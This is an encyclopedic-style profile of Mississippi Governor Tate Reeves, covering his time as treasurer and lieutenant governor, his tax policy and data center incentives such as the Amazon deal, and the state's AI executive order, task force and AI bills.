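# Tate Reeves: Career and Public Positions of Mississippi's Governor

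## From bank portfolio manager to treasurer and lieutenant governor, 1996–2020

Jonathan Tate Reeves (born June 5, 1974) is a Republican politician who has been governor of Mississippi since January 14, 2020. He has held statewide office continuously since he was 29, first as state treasurer from January 2004 to January 2012, then as lieutenant governor until he became governor. His governorship has included the recruitment of data centers and a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI.

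Reeves had much more power in his second office, lieutenant governor, than in his first, treasurer. Mississippi's treasurer manages money that others have decided to raise, borrow and spend, while the lieutenant governor can keep many proposals to raise, borrow or spend money from reaching a vote in the state Senate.

### Investment work and the first campaign

Reeves grew up in Florence, in Rankin County, and earned a degree in economics from Millsaps College in Jackson in 1996. His biography from the Office of Governor Tate Reeves also lists the Chartered Financial Analyst designation. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, awards it to people who pass three exams in investment analysis, portfolio management and professional ethics and have several years of relevant work experience. It is not an accounting qualification and has little to do with running a bank.

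Reeves started at Park South Corporation, a subsidiary of Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which later became part of the regional bank AmSouth. In 2000 he moved to Trustmark National Bank as a portfolio manager, choosing investments for customers. He resigned in 2003 to run for treasurer, his first campaign. His opponent in the Republican runoff, the 73-year-old former legislator and transportation commissioner Wayne Burkes, accused him of misleading voters by claiming experience in bank management. Reeves answered that he had always described the job as managing customers' investments, as Cassreino reported in *Burkes questions Reeves' experience in GOP runoff* (2003). Reeves won the runoff with 72 percent of the vote.

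He had a reasonable case that the work was relevant. He told Brookhaven's Daily Leader in September 2003 that part of it was handling the proceeds of bond issues for cities, counties and school districts. "My career has mirrored the duties of the state treasurer," he said (*Treasurer candidate pushes 'Watchdog Plan'*, 2003). His "Watchdog Plan" had four parts: wider marketing of the state's college savings programs, revenue forecasts from a panel that included economists and business leaders, a preference for investing state money with Mississippi institutions where returns allowed, and public red, yellow or green ratings for bills based on their effect on state finances.

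### Why Gary Anderson lost

In the November election Reeves beat the Democrat Gary Anderson by 51.8 percent to 46.6. Anderson was the stronger candidate on paper. He had worked in finance for 22 years, seven of them as a senior vice president at Union Planters bank, and had run the state's Department of Finance and Administration from 2000 to 2003. A 2003 Greenwood Commonwealth column, *Anderson has all credentials*, described him as the front-runner in a field of six. He was also Black, and no Black candidate had won statewide office in Mississippi since Reconstruction.

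Several observers thought race had cost Anderson the job, according to accounts Ashton Pittman gathered for the Jackson Free Press in 2019. Leslie McLemore, a political scientist at Jackson State University, had said days before the vote that there would have been no contest if Anderson were not Black. Tim Kalich, who edited the newspaper in McComb, wrote afterwards that he found it hard to attribute the defeat to anything else, and pointed to a late Reeves attack ad that prominently featured Anderson's photograph. Rickey Cole, who had a partisan interest as chairman of the state Democratic Party at the time, accused Republicans of playing on race throughout the campaign season.

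The Reeves campaign had a simpler explanation, that Anderson had raised and spent far less. Anderson partly agreed. In a 2007 interview he called his own effort "a poor man's campaign" and said he could not match the money that reached Reeves near the end. But he also blamed Haley Barbour, the Republican candidate for governor, for exploiting the fight over the Confederate emblem on the state flag. Reeves's father, who had founded a heating and air-conditioning company, gave $115,000. That is about a quarter of the $439,113 in contributions that Ballotpedia's *Tate Reeves* records for the race, though the true share may be smaller because Ballotpedia warns that its figures may be incomplete.

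The Jackson Free Press noted that Reeves denied his ads were meant to remind voters of Anderson's race. After taking office in 2004, he told The Clarion-Ledger, Jackson's daily newspaper, that journalists had written about race even though "the facts and numbers did not support their argument." He added that a qualified Black candidate could win statewide, but only one who shared the "ideals and principles" of most Mississippians.

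Jim Hood, a white Democrat, won the race for attorney general on the same ballot with 63 percent, so a general turn against Democrats cannot account for Anderson's defeat. But Hood faced a different opponent in a different campaign, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of race from that of money. Anderson lost by about 44,600 votes out of 865,000, a margin either could have produced. They may not have been separate causes, since the ad with the photograph cost money to run.

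### What he did as treasurer

The treasurer receives the state's money, invests it, pays the state's bills and issues its bonds, according to the Mississippi Treasury's *Your Treasury*. The office also runs the college savings plans and passes tax revenue on to counties and cities. The treasurer sits on more than a dozen boards, including the State Bond Commission and the board of the public employees' pension system. But the legislature decides how much the state taxes, spends and borrows.

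Reeves could do little about state debt beyond arguing for less borrowing. In January 2008 he urged lawmakers to approve fewer projects that required it. He told them that more than $400 million in state funding would go to repaying debt that year, at the expense of schools, prisons and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Meanwhile, the state College Board was asking for $130 million for its campuses, according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Lawmakers say fewer bond projects to get the OK this session* (2008).

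He had more control over the cost of existing debt. In March 2009 the state sold about $101 million of refunding bonds, which replace older bonds on cheaper terms. The three series together saved $4.6 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *Refundings Net Savings*. The refinancing was competent, but it covered only roughly 3 percent of the state's general obligation bonds. Mississippi then had about $3.1 billion of these bonds outstanding, and lawmakers had authorized another $1.1 billion that the state had not yet issued. Much of the existing debt had paid for economic development projects, the kind of spending Reeves would later champion as governor.

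Reeves had the most trouble with college savings. The Mississippi Prepaid Affordable College Tuition program, or MPACT, began in 1996. Families pay for future tuition at today's prices, the state invests the money, and the state must cover any shortfall. By December 2008, returns were poor, tuition was still rising, and the plan had a multimillion-dollar deficit. Reeves toured the state to recruit new participants, hoping their cash would make the plan more viable, the Magnolia Tribune reported in *Prepaid college tuition plan feeling financial turbulence* (2008). The chairman of the House Education Committee worried that taxpayers might have to cover the shortfall.

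Each new contract brings in cash now but commits the plan to paying tuition later, so that remedy increases the shortfall if contracts are priced too low. Lynn Fitch, the Republican who succeeded Reeves in 2012, came to think this had happened. She stopped new enrollment when the plan held 76.8 percent of the money it needed and was $94 million short, the Associated Press reported in *Fitch Suspends College Tuition Program*. Its investments had earned 0.6 percent the year before, compared with the 7.8 percent a year its actuaries required. Fitch later said the plan had priced its contracts inconsistently and failed to raise prices over time, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *MPACT*. Some of that pricing predated Reeves, but as treasurer he had chaired the college savings board for eight years.

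Reeves said the suspension surprised him. He argued that such plans should be judged over the long term, not by one year's earnings, and that the state also had to weigh the value of producing more college graduates. Later events partly support him. In the Mississippi Treasury's *MPACT is 100.1% Funded*, David McRae recounted that the plan's funding had slipped to 72 percent by the time he became treasurer in January 2020. It then passed 100 percent after the board revised its actuarial assumptions and the investments returned 27 percent in a single year. Much of the recovery came from that exceptional year, and taxpayers carried the risk until then.

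None of this hurt Reeves with voters, who re-elected him treasurer in 2007 with 60.5 percent of the vote. In 2011 he beat state senator Billy Hewes, 57 percent to 43, in the Republican primary for lieutenant governor, then won the general election with 80 percent and no Democrat on the ballot. He won re-election in 2015 with about 60 percent.

### How a lieutenant governor stops a bill

In 2011, Reeves told a Republican women's group that he was running for one of the most powerful seats in state government, the Picayune Item reported in *Reeves says he wants lieutenant governor post to influence state's future* (2011). Little in the state constitution suggests that the office is so powerful, since it makes the lieutenant governor president of the Senate with a vote only in a tie.

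The power comes from the Senate's own rules, under which the lieutenant governor appoints the standing committees and refers every bill to one of them, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State's *A Bicentennial History of Mississippi*. A bill reaches the full Senate only after a committee has dealt with it, and the chairman can often let it die with little or no debate, as the Associated Press explained in *Both parties in new Mississippi Senate leadership roles*. So a lieutenant governor who dislikes a bill can send it to a chairman who also dislikes it and owes the lieutenant governor the chairmanship, and the bill can die without any senator casting a recorded vote against it.

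Two senators challenged this arrangement in 1986, suing Lieutenant Governor Brad Dye on the grounds that an executive officer could not exercise the Senate's powers. A lower court largely agreed, but the Supreme Court of Mississippi reversed that decision in *Dye v. State Ex Rel. Hale* (1987). The justices reasoned that the constitution lets the Senate write its own rules, and that the Senate may use them to give its president such powers. They found lieutenant governors appointing committees as early as 1870, but dated the modern strength of the office to new rules that Dye proposed in 1980. Since senators grant these powers, they can also take them back, so a lieutenant governor can hold up a popular bill only as long as they tolerate it.

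The Levin Center's *State Oversight Report Mississippi* (2021) rates the lieutenant governor as apparently more powerful than the governor. It cites the lieutenant governor's power to choose committee chairmen and to chair the Joint Legislative Budget Committee, a panel of lawmakers that works on the state budget.

### Medicaid and the fuel tax

Reeves used the position to keep Medicaid expansion from a vote on the Senate floor. The federal Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to extend Medicaid to more adults with low incomes, and a 2012 U.S. Supreme Court ruling let states decline without losing the Medicaid money they already received. Reeves strongly opposed accepting and called the proposal "Obamacare expansion," which tied it to a Democratic president. His critics argued that expansion would help the state's rural hospitals. Almost half of those hospitals were close to bankruptcy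 even before the COVID-19 pandemic, and uninsured patients often cannot pay their bills. Both of his Republican rivals for governor in 2019, the former state Supreme Court justice Bill Waller Jr. and the legislator Robert Foster, also favored some version of expansion to help the hospitals.

Reeves's blocking of Medicaid expansion may have made less difference than his opponents assume. In February 2021, a year after he had left the lieutenant governor's office, Senate Republicans rejected a plan to cover about 300,000 more people. By keeping the question off the floor, he had spared senators from taking a public position, but it is far from clear that a majority of them supported expansion.

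He also blocked an increase in the fuel tax to pay for repairs to roads and bridges. He had opposed tax increases since his first campaign, when he promised to lobby legislators against them and complained that state and local taxes in Mississippi were among the highest in the Southeast. Supporters of the increase, again including Waller, pointed to the many bridges in the state with structural defects. Reeves's objection to the tax did not address where else the repair money should come from.

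### Budgets and tax cuts

The Office of Governor Tate Reeves credits his management of the budget in those years with helping to fill the state's reserve, the Rainy Day Fund, to more than $550 million, then a record, and with reducing the overall debt burden. It also credits him with proposing the Taxpayer Pay Raise Act, a personal income tax cut that it calls the largest tax cut in state history. He signed a larger one as governor in 2022.

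These claims should be discounted somewhat, because a lieutenant governor has great influence over what the Senate passes but much less over the House, which must approve the same budget, and Phil Bryant, then the governor, had to sign it. Still, from his 2003 campaign onward, Reeves consistently wanted lower taxes, less borrowing and money in reserve, and as lieutenant governor he could do more than recommend them. His opponents in the Medicaid and road disputes objected that money held in reserve or returned to taxpayers was not being spent on hospitals or bridges.

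He also worked on issues other than the budget. Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, lists a 2012 award from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute for the passage of a "Sunshine Act" that required an open process for granting the state's legal contracts. It also lists a 2013 award from a national charter school group. His official biography says he pushed for stronger reporting requirements on incentive programs, the public money and tax relief that states use to attract companies and that he would later offer as governor.

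## Governor since 2020: elections, taxes and the recruitment of industry

Reeves won both of his races for governor by narrow margins for a Mississippi Republican. In 2019 he finished first in the Republican primary without a majority, then beat Bill Waller Jr. in the runoff, 54.3 percent to 45.7. In the general election he defeated Jim Hood, the Democratic attorney general, 51.9 percent to 46.8. Donald Trump held a rally for him days before the vote. In 2023 Reeves beat Brandon Presley, a Democrat on the commission that regulates the state's utilities, by a smaller margin, 50.9 percent to 47.7, or about 26,600 votes.

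The state's term limit bars Reeves from running in November 2027. He proposed a budget in November 2026, before his last legislative session, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Gov. Tate Reeves issues FY2028 executive budget recommendations* (2026). In June 2026, he warned that the state's progress would stop if voters chose the wrong successor, the station reported in *'It can be lost'* (2026).

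### The pandemic, the flag and the welfare lawsuit

In March 2020 Reeves issued an order that classified most public places as essential services, which clashed with stricter closures that some cities had already imposed. Mayors complained, and within days he amended the order, saying he had not meant to override local decisions. He told residents to stay at home in April, required masks statewide only from August 4 to September 30, and otherwise set mask rules county by county. He ended most restrictions in the spring of 2021 and later joined a lawsuit against President Joe Biden's vaccine rules for employers, which Reeves called "tyranny."

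Mississippi's flag still carried a Confederate emblem in June 2020, when the George Floyd protests revived the argument over it. Reeves first said that only a referendum should change the flag, then said he would sign a bill if the legislature passed one. The legislature passed a bill on June 28, by 91 to 23 in the House and 37 to 14 in the Senate, and Reeves signed it. He has nonetheless proclaimed April Confederate Heritage Month every year.

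In July 2022 the state's welfare agency dismissed Brad Pigott, the former federal prosecutor leading its lawsuit to recover misspent welfare money. Pigott had just subpoenaed a university athletic foundation about a volleyball stadium built partly with welfare money, and he said he was dismissed because of the subpoena. The agency's director said Pigott had sent it without consulting the agency. Reeves backed the dismissal and accused Pigott of having a political agenda. Critics suspected a personal motive because a friend of Reeves had received a $1.4 million fitness contract from the same funds, though the spending took place before Reeves became governor.

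### His economic argument

Reeves set out his economic case most fully in a January 2025 speech, published by his office as *Governor Reeves Gives State of the State Address* (2025). He argued that states compete for companies, which compare what each site will cost and how soon they can open there. Mississippi, he said, can win with low taxes, quick permits, plentiful electricity and trained workers. In his account, the companies' investment then creates better-paid jobs, which keep families who might otherwise leave the state.

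Reeves particularly emphasized electricity, saying that when companies learn the state can supply it, "their eyes light up and their wallets open up." He also pointed out that Texas, Tennessee and Florida have no income tax and that Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia were cutting theirs.

This argument relies on the claims that taxes decide where companies build and that a large investment raises the incomes of many residents. He gave too little support for either claim, and the second depends on how many people the finished project employs.

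### The campaign against the income tax

Reeves has wanted to abolish the personal income tax since he was lieutenant governor. Companies do not pay this tax on their profits, so abolishing it could affect recruitment only through their employees and the owners of smaller businesses who report profits as personal income.

In November 2021, the credit-rating agency Fitch Ratings raised concerns that the state could not afford Reeves's tax plans. Lawmakers then moved more gradually than he wanted. A 2022 law replaced the graduated income tax with a flat one, at 4.7 percent in 2024 and 4.4 percent in 2025. On March 27, 2025, Reeves signed House Bill 1, which sets the rate at 4 percent for 2026 and then lowers it by a quarter point each year until it reaches 3 percent in 2030. From 2031 it falls further, eventually to zero, but only if the state meets revenue goals, according to EY's *Mississippi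 lowers personal income tax rates in future years* (2025).

Those goals are much weaker than the Senate intended. To slow further cuts, senators meant to require that revenue growth over spending reach 85 percent of a benchmark. The text they passed read ".85%," a hundredth of the intended threshold, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Gov. Reeves signs bill phasing out Mississippi's income tax into law*. House leaders, who favored faster repeal, accepted the flawed version instead of negotiating a new one.

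Reeves blamed "liberal activists" for claims that the tax overhaul bill contained mistakes. The Republican leaders of both chambers then acknowledged that it did, according to Our Tupelo's *Gov. Reeves signs typo tax overhaul bill into law*. Reeves signed the bill and announced "a complete elimination of the individual income tax" in a statement from his office. That overstates the law, since Mississippi still taxes income and will still do so when he leaves office. A later legislature can also change the schedule for eliminating the tax.

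The bill also cut the grocery tax and raised the gasoline tax, a step Reeves had blocked as lieutenant governor. Senate Finance Committee Chairman Josh Harkins, a Republican, estimated that lowering the income tax from 4 percent to 3 percent would cost the state $407 million in revenue, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi governor signs income, grocery tax cuts and gas tax increase*. At that rate, eliminating the remaining 3 percent would cost about $1.2 billion more.

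Most of the loss Fitch warned about therefore still lies ahead, so its warning remains largely untested. The state made its first cuts in unusually good years. Replying to the 2025 address, David Blount, a Democratic senator from Jackson, argued that federal pandemic money had propped up the state's finances and would not return, and that the income tax pays for a third of the general fund, SuperTalk Mississippi reported. Reeves answered that new investment would make up the difference.

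### How the Amazon deal worked

The largest test of that answer began in January 2024, when Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, proposed to spend $10 billion on two data center complexes in Madison County, north of Jackson. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including training and running AI models. Amazon Web Services rents out this computing power.

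Reeves announced the project on Wednesday, January 24, and called a special session for the next day. He withheld the company's name until legislators had approved the incentives, the Associated Press reported. On Thursday the House passed two bills that created a "Project Atlas" fund and put $44 million into it for the Mississippi Development Authority, the state's recruiting agency. The Senate drafted a third bill containing the tax terms, and the House passed it that afternoon by 120 to 2, according to the Mississippi House of Representatives' *Week of January 22, 2024* (2024). Reeves signed it on January 30.

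Some senators had asked whether anyone had vetted the unnamed company. Bill Cork, who runs the development authority, replied that anyone with a retirement account had already done so, according to the Star Herald (2024). County officials and the local power company, Entergy Mississippi, had been working on the project for about five years, since before Reeves was governor. Reeves's part was to settle the state's terms and get them through the legislature in a day.

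The Associated Press put the job-training share of the $44 million at $32 million, and the Star Herald put it at $35 million. Another $5 million went to site development. The state also lent Madison County $215.1 million, mostly for sewers, with smaller sums for roads, water and a fire station. The Madison County Journal's *Lawmakers approve plan for $10B Amazon project* gives the interest rate as 4 percent. Amazon is to cover the repayments through fees it pays the county in place of property taxes.

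The tax relief came on top of this:

- a full exemption from corporate income tax for 10 years
- a rebate of 3.15 percent of eligible construction costs
- a full exemption from sales and use tax on equipment

Accounts differ on how long the equipment exemption lasts. The Star Herald reported that all the tax incentives end in 2057, but a July 2026 article that Our Tupelo republished as *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* describes the equipment exemption as permanent. The difference matters because companies replace servers, usually a data center's most expensive equipment, every few years.

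In return, Amazon promised 1,000 jobs with average pay of at least $66,000. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2001* (2024) requires binding commitments on jobs and investment, but it counts jobs at Amazon's contractors and on-site suppliers toward the 1,000. If Amazon falls short, the state "may" demand some or all of its money back, so a future administration would have to decide whether to seek repayment and how much.

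### What the state paid per job

The $44 million works out to $44,000 for each promised job, or $12,000 without the $32 million for training, which could help workers even if they never join Amazon. Both figures understate the deal's cost because they exclude the loan and all of the tax relief.

Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies, values the package at $259 million, or $259,000 a job. That figure adds the county loan to the $44 million, which overstates the cost because the county should repay the loan. But it also omits the tax relief, which understates the cost. The construction rebate alone would match the state's $44 million once Amazon had spent about $1.4 billion on eligible work. At the state's general sales tax rate of 7 percent, the exemption would save Amazon $70 million on each $1 billion of servers.

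The development authority rejects this way of counting. It says the tax breaks cost nothing, because the state would have collected no revenue if Amazon had built elsewhere. That is true only if the incentives changed Amazon's decision. State auditors in Georgia estimated in 2025 that 70 percent of the data centers there would have been built without the tax exemption, although they found that repealing it might deter companies. Georgia already had a large data center industry around Atlanta, so the share could well be lower in Mississippi.

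Amazon's account of its decision to expand partly supports Reeves's argument, in which power and speed are central. Its officials credited speed, workforce training and coordination with the utility, according to Stribling (2026), in *Amazon announces additional $12 billion for data centers in central Mississippi*. But Amazon already had its tax terms by then and had little reason to mention them.

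The state economist's office projected that the state would receive $41.3 million in revenue during construction and $153.7 million over the first 15 years of operation, about $10 million a year. That return may be modest for the state, but the deal looks good for Madison County, where local governments stand to gain much more. Amazon is due to pay the county an estimated $28 million in 2027, and local officials expect over $1 billion in the first decade for the county, its schools, a city and a community college.

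### The standard program

Other data center companies have mostly used a standing program that needs no special session. It exempts approved companies from sales tax on certain initial materials and equipment for 10 years, and from income and franchise taxes. A company must invest at least $20 million and create at least 20 jobs that pay 125 percent of the state's average wage. The legislature lowered these minimums from $50 million, 50 jobs and 150 percent in 2019, while Reeves still presided over the Senate. The development authority had requested the change, and legislators said the state needed it to attract more data centers.

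Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First argues that the thresholds suit an industry that no longer exists, since a project can now cost billions and still need few workers. Counties can also cut a company's property taxes by up to two-thirds. The Center for Economic Accountability, an advocacy group, named the $10 billion Compass data center in Meridian the worst economic development deal of the year, but Meridian's mayor, Percy Bland, expects the project to double the city's budget over eight to 10 years.

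### Amazon's expansion to $25 billion

Amazon has since more than doubled its plans. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves, in *Amazon continues Mississippi expansion* (2026), gave the following amounts.

| Announced | Site | Planned spending | Promised jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Madison County | $10 billion | 1,000 |
| November 2025 | Vicksburg | $3 billion | 200 |
| April 2026 | Madison County expansion | $11 billion | 700 |
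| April 2026 | Clinton | $1 billion | 100 |
| Total | | $25 billion | 2,000 |

The release describes these sums as planned, but it also quotes Cork as saying that Amazon "has invested $25 billion and created 2,000 high-quality jobs." That was wrong in April 2026, when Amazon had only just announced almost half of the money. Our Tupelo's *How will Amazon's data centers impact Mississippians' electric bills?* reported that year that only one of Amazon's four sites, Canton in Madison County, was already running. By July Amazon had completed five buildings in the county, and officials had held an opening at Clinton.

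The expansion also needs a lot of electricity. Entergy is building three power plants, and its chief executive, Haley Fisackerly, told Stribling that the law makes Amazon pay every added cost of serving its sites. Fisackerly projected that rates in five years would be 16 percent lower than they would have been without Amazon, though customers could still pay more than they do now.

### The $32 billion and the state's economy

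Reeves's best-known figure is $32 billion of private investment, a total he described in his 2025 address as "since 2020." Some accounts assign it all to 2024, but the projects he listed for that year add up to only about $14 billion.

He was less careful about whether companies had spent the money. He said that Mississippi had "announced" the $32 billion, then in the next sentence that it had "flowed into Mississippi." Much of it cannot have arrived by then, because Amazon had broken ground only in May 2024 and Reeves had attended the groundbreaking for Compass the day before the speech. If the total includes both, these two unfinished data center projects made up more than 60 percent of it.

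Data centers have dominated the announcements since then. AVAIO Digital plans a $6 billion complex in Rankin County, SpaceXAI (then called xAI) announced $20 billion for Southaven, and Amazon added $15 billion. These total $41 billion, more than Reeves had claimed for his first five years.

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested in them. A week before the Amazon vote, the legislature approved incentives for a battery plant in Marshall County, backed by three truck and engine makers, with a promised 2,000 jobs at an average salary of $66,000. The plant's investment of about $2 billion comes to $1 million per job, compared with $12.5 million across Amazon's four projects. Construction crews, local suppliers and the taxes Amazon pays to schools and cities narrow the gap, but the direct effect on wages is small. The development authority estimates that Amazon's data centers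 add $3.3 billion a year to a state economy of $165 billion. At $66,000 each, 2,000 jobs would pay $132 million a year, or 4 percent of that $3.3 billion.

Reeves also told legislators in 2025 that unemployment had reached a record low, and that Mississippi ranked third in the country for economic growth and fourth for growth in income per person. Those rankings measure growth from a low base, and federal figures still showed Mississippi with the lowest income per person of any state. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and the share of Mississippi adults who are working or looking for work is among the smallest in the country.

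He had said in the same speech that the goal was families, "not statistics," and that he wanted people to stay and raise their children in the state. The Census Bureau counted 2.96 million residents in April 2020 and estimated 2.94 million in July 2024. Deaths outnumbered births over that period, so the decline does not prove that people were leaving, but the investment had not yet led to population growth.

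## State AI policy under Reeves and the question of who regulates AI

Reeves's AI policy mostly concerns how state agencies use AI and how schools and colleges teach it. The laws he has signed that restrict private uses of AI are narrow, covering election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and sexual images of children. Mississippi has no comprehensive AI law, and it is unclear whether Reeves thinks states should be free to pass one.

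### Executive Order 1584

Reeves signed Executive Order 1584 on January 8, 2025. It was Mississippi's first executive order on AI, according to the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *Governor Reeves Issues Executive Order to Foster Stakeholder Collaboration*. He had called for an AI task force the year before, but the legislation died (Jeter, 2025, *AI-related executive order signed by Governor Reeves*). The order let him start without the legislature. It directs state agencies and places no duties on private companies.

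Most of the work fell to the technology department. It had to list the AI systems that agencies were planning, testing, buying, developing or using, and evaluate the agencies' AI policies. It also had to work with agencies and the private sector to draft statewide policy recommendations, according to StateScoop's *Mississippi governor signs AI order after task force bill flops*.

The department counted 232 active and planned AI projects in 2025, up from 63 in 2024 and 11 in 2018, according to the Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force's *Report One* (2026). About 70 percent of the projects were already in use. Microsoft supplied 36 percent of the projects and OpenAI 20 percent. The most common type was generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Arts Commission had 19 projects, as many as the Department of Environmental Quality, so the number of projects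 is a poor guide to how much an agency relies on AI.

An inventory also doesn't show whether the systems work well or treat people fairly. Connecticut, Maryland, Vermont, Virginia and Washington require agencies to assess the effects of their AI systems, partly to catch discrimination. Mississippi's technology department has a policy on acceptable uses of AI, but only its own staff and contractors must follow it. The department encourages other agencies to write similar policies.

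When he signed the order, Reeves said, "There are a lot of benefits and risks associated with this technology." The risks he named were to privacy, security and people's rights. He also hoped AI would make government more efficient and help the state "attract even more record-breaking" investments, and gave Amazon's data centers as an example.

Reeves did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI in his statements announcing the order, the 2025 training programs or the 2026 education framework. Those announcements were about public services and jobs, so the omission does not show that he dismisses such dangers, but nothing in them suggests that the dangers have shaped his policy.

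### The AIR Task Force

Reeves got his task force two months later, when he signed Senate Bill 2426 on March 18, 2025, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr's *Mississippi*. The law created the Artificial Intelligence Regulation (AIR) Task Force, which must report to the legislature every year through 2027. Its members must review AI laws elsewhere, draft any changes that Mississippi's laws need, recommend good practices for agencies and propose ways to fund AI projects. The law places no requirements on anyone outside government, and legislators don't have to follow the task force's advice.

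A senator and a representative chair the task force. The other five voting members are the heads, or their stand-ins, of:

- the technology department
- the state Office of Homeland Security
- the Mississippi National Guard
- the attorney general's office
- the Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Network (MAIN), a state initiative that provides AI courses and training

The governor appoints no one to the task force. Amazon Web Services and the AI chipmaker NVIDIA each have a nonvoting adviser on it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the rules it might recommend, while no member represents consumers or workers.

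The first report, in January 2026, was cautious. Speakers at the hearings had generally advised the task force to "wait and see." They worried that different rules in Mississippi, Tennessee and Arkansas would hold back new products. Kollin Napier, who directs MAIN, advised the state to apply existing law when people misuse AI and to avoid broad requirements for advance approval.

The task force's two recommendations were that the legislature adopt the federal definition of artificial intelligence and that state agencies and local governments tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Members had considered extending disclosure to documents and web pages, but they feared that agencies would attach an uninformative blanket notice that AI might have been involved.

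That was a sensible reason to keep the rule narrow, but not to limit it to government chatbots. The report itself described a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a 23-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT.

Legislators acted on the first recommendation within weeks. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) only defines AI, describing it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. Reeves approved it on March 9, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; define* (2026). The definition may be useful in later laws, but it imposes no requirements by itself. The legislature has not enacted the chatbot rule.

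The report's discussion of risk covers privacy, cyberattacks, education, jobs, ethics, and AI's use of energy and water. It treats superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, as hypothetical, and says only that developing it would raise "significant ethical and existential considerations." It also classes ChatGPT among systems limited to a single area of expertise. That was plainly wrong by 2026, and it is a serious mistake in a document meant to inform legislators.

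The task force planned subcommittees on education, health care, agriculture, public safety, the needs of private industry and other subjects. According to *Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Network executive director explains state AI Task Force mission* (Elliott, 2026), by July 2026 it was holding meetings around the state on AI's uses, benefits and consequences.

### Training programs and the education framework

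Reeves has done more to teach people to use AI than to regulate it. In November 2024 his office gave $7.1 million to Mississippi Gulf Coast Community College to expand MAIN across the state. Two larger announcements followed in June 2025.

The first was the Mississippi AI Talent Accelerator Program, which awarded $9.1 million to eight universities and colleges. Its purpose, according to Mississippi State University's *Governor Reeves Announces Launch of Mississippi AI Talent Accelerator Program*, is to support Amazon's expansion in the state, but the grants cover a much wider range of work. Mississippi State received the most, $2.2 million, partly for two faculty positions and a certificate in managing data center construction. The University of Southern Mississippi received $1.24 million, largely for a laboratory that applies AI to ports and shipping. Alcorn State received $1.15 million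 to teach basic digital and AI skills in the southwest of the state and to expand telehealth. Recipients must seek private money, but the program places no obligations on other institutions or companies.

Six days later the state signed a memorandum of understanding with NVIDIA. The company is to help colleges develop AI courses and to provide teaching materials, experts and ways to earn professional certificates. The state is to help pay for equipment, internet access and training in poor and rural communities. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves described these terms in *State of Mississippi to advance artificial intelligence education, innovation and workforce development* (2025).

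The aim is to train at least 10,000 people, but the agreement is nonbinding, and the terms the governor's office published include no deadline or budget. Reeves nonetheless called it "monumental" and "game-changing." NVIDIA also stands to gain, since the courses will use its training materials.

There is little evidence yet of what these programs have achieved. The task force's report, which came seven months after the talent program began, lists the grants but not how many people they had trained. In the report, Amazon said its training programs with state agencies and two community colleges had reached more than 6,500 learners and job seekers. Amazon did not say how many had found work as a result.

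Amazon is also a partner in the state's AI Innovation Hub, where university students build trial AI systems, mostly for state agencies. A year after its launch, the hub had received 30 proposals, and three were active projects, including one on food insecurity.

In May 2026 the state released the Statewide AI Framework, which sets out the AI skills people should learn at each stage from elementary school through their careers. It covers 11 areas, including ethics, cybersecurity, and practical uses in farming, manufacturing and health care. Schools and employers can choose whether to use it. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Governor Reeves Announces Launch of Mississippi Statewide AI Framework* (2026) describes it as "not a curriculum or mandate." Reeves said the framework would give students, teachers and training programs "a clear roadmap."

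### AI bills, 2024–2026

Ungovr lists no AI bill that Reeves vetoed. Several AI bills never reached him because the legislature did not pass them, including a proposed ban on AI providing professional mental health care, which failed in February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Mississippi 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026).

| Bill | Year | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 2577 | 2024 | Election deepfakes | Signed |
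| House Bill 1126 | 2024 | Children's online safety, including computer-generated sexual images | Signed |
| Senate Bill 2426 | 2025 | AIR Task Force | Signed |
| House Bill 1723 | 2026 | Definition of AI | Signed |
| Senate Bill 2046 | 2026 | Rights over one's name, likeness and voice | Died in House committee |
| Senate Bill 2050 | 2026 | Disclosure of AI in political ads | Died in House committee |
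| House Bill 1720 | 2026 | AI in mental health care | Failed |

Of the four bills he signed, only the two from 2024 bind people outside government. Senate Bill 2577 makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person depicted, if the aim is to injure a candidate, influence the result or deter people from voting. A disclaimer is a defense. Offenders face imprisonment and fines of up to $10,000, according to the law firm Orrick.

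House Bill 1126 made computer-generated sexual images of children part of the state's child exploitation law, according to MultiState's *Mississippi AI Policy Overview*. Most of its other provisions concern social media. Minors need a parent's permission to open an account, and platforms may not sell minors' personal information. WCBI's *Governor signs bill enacting more protections for children online* reported that the bill followed the death of a teenager from Starkville and passed both chambers without opposition.

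A later law, House Bill 1308, removed the requirement that a fake image appear to show an identifiable child. Prosecutors no longer have to connect the image to a particular child, which would be difficult when AI has invented the child.

### Federal preemption and the AI moratorium

Under federal preemption, Congress can override state laws on subjects it has the power to regulate, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can set one standard for the whole country. In 2025 it considered a third option, which was to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws before it had written a national one.

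The budget bill that the House passed on May 22, 2025, would have barred states for 10 years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Senators then discussed a five-year compromise tied to federal money for broadband. They voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

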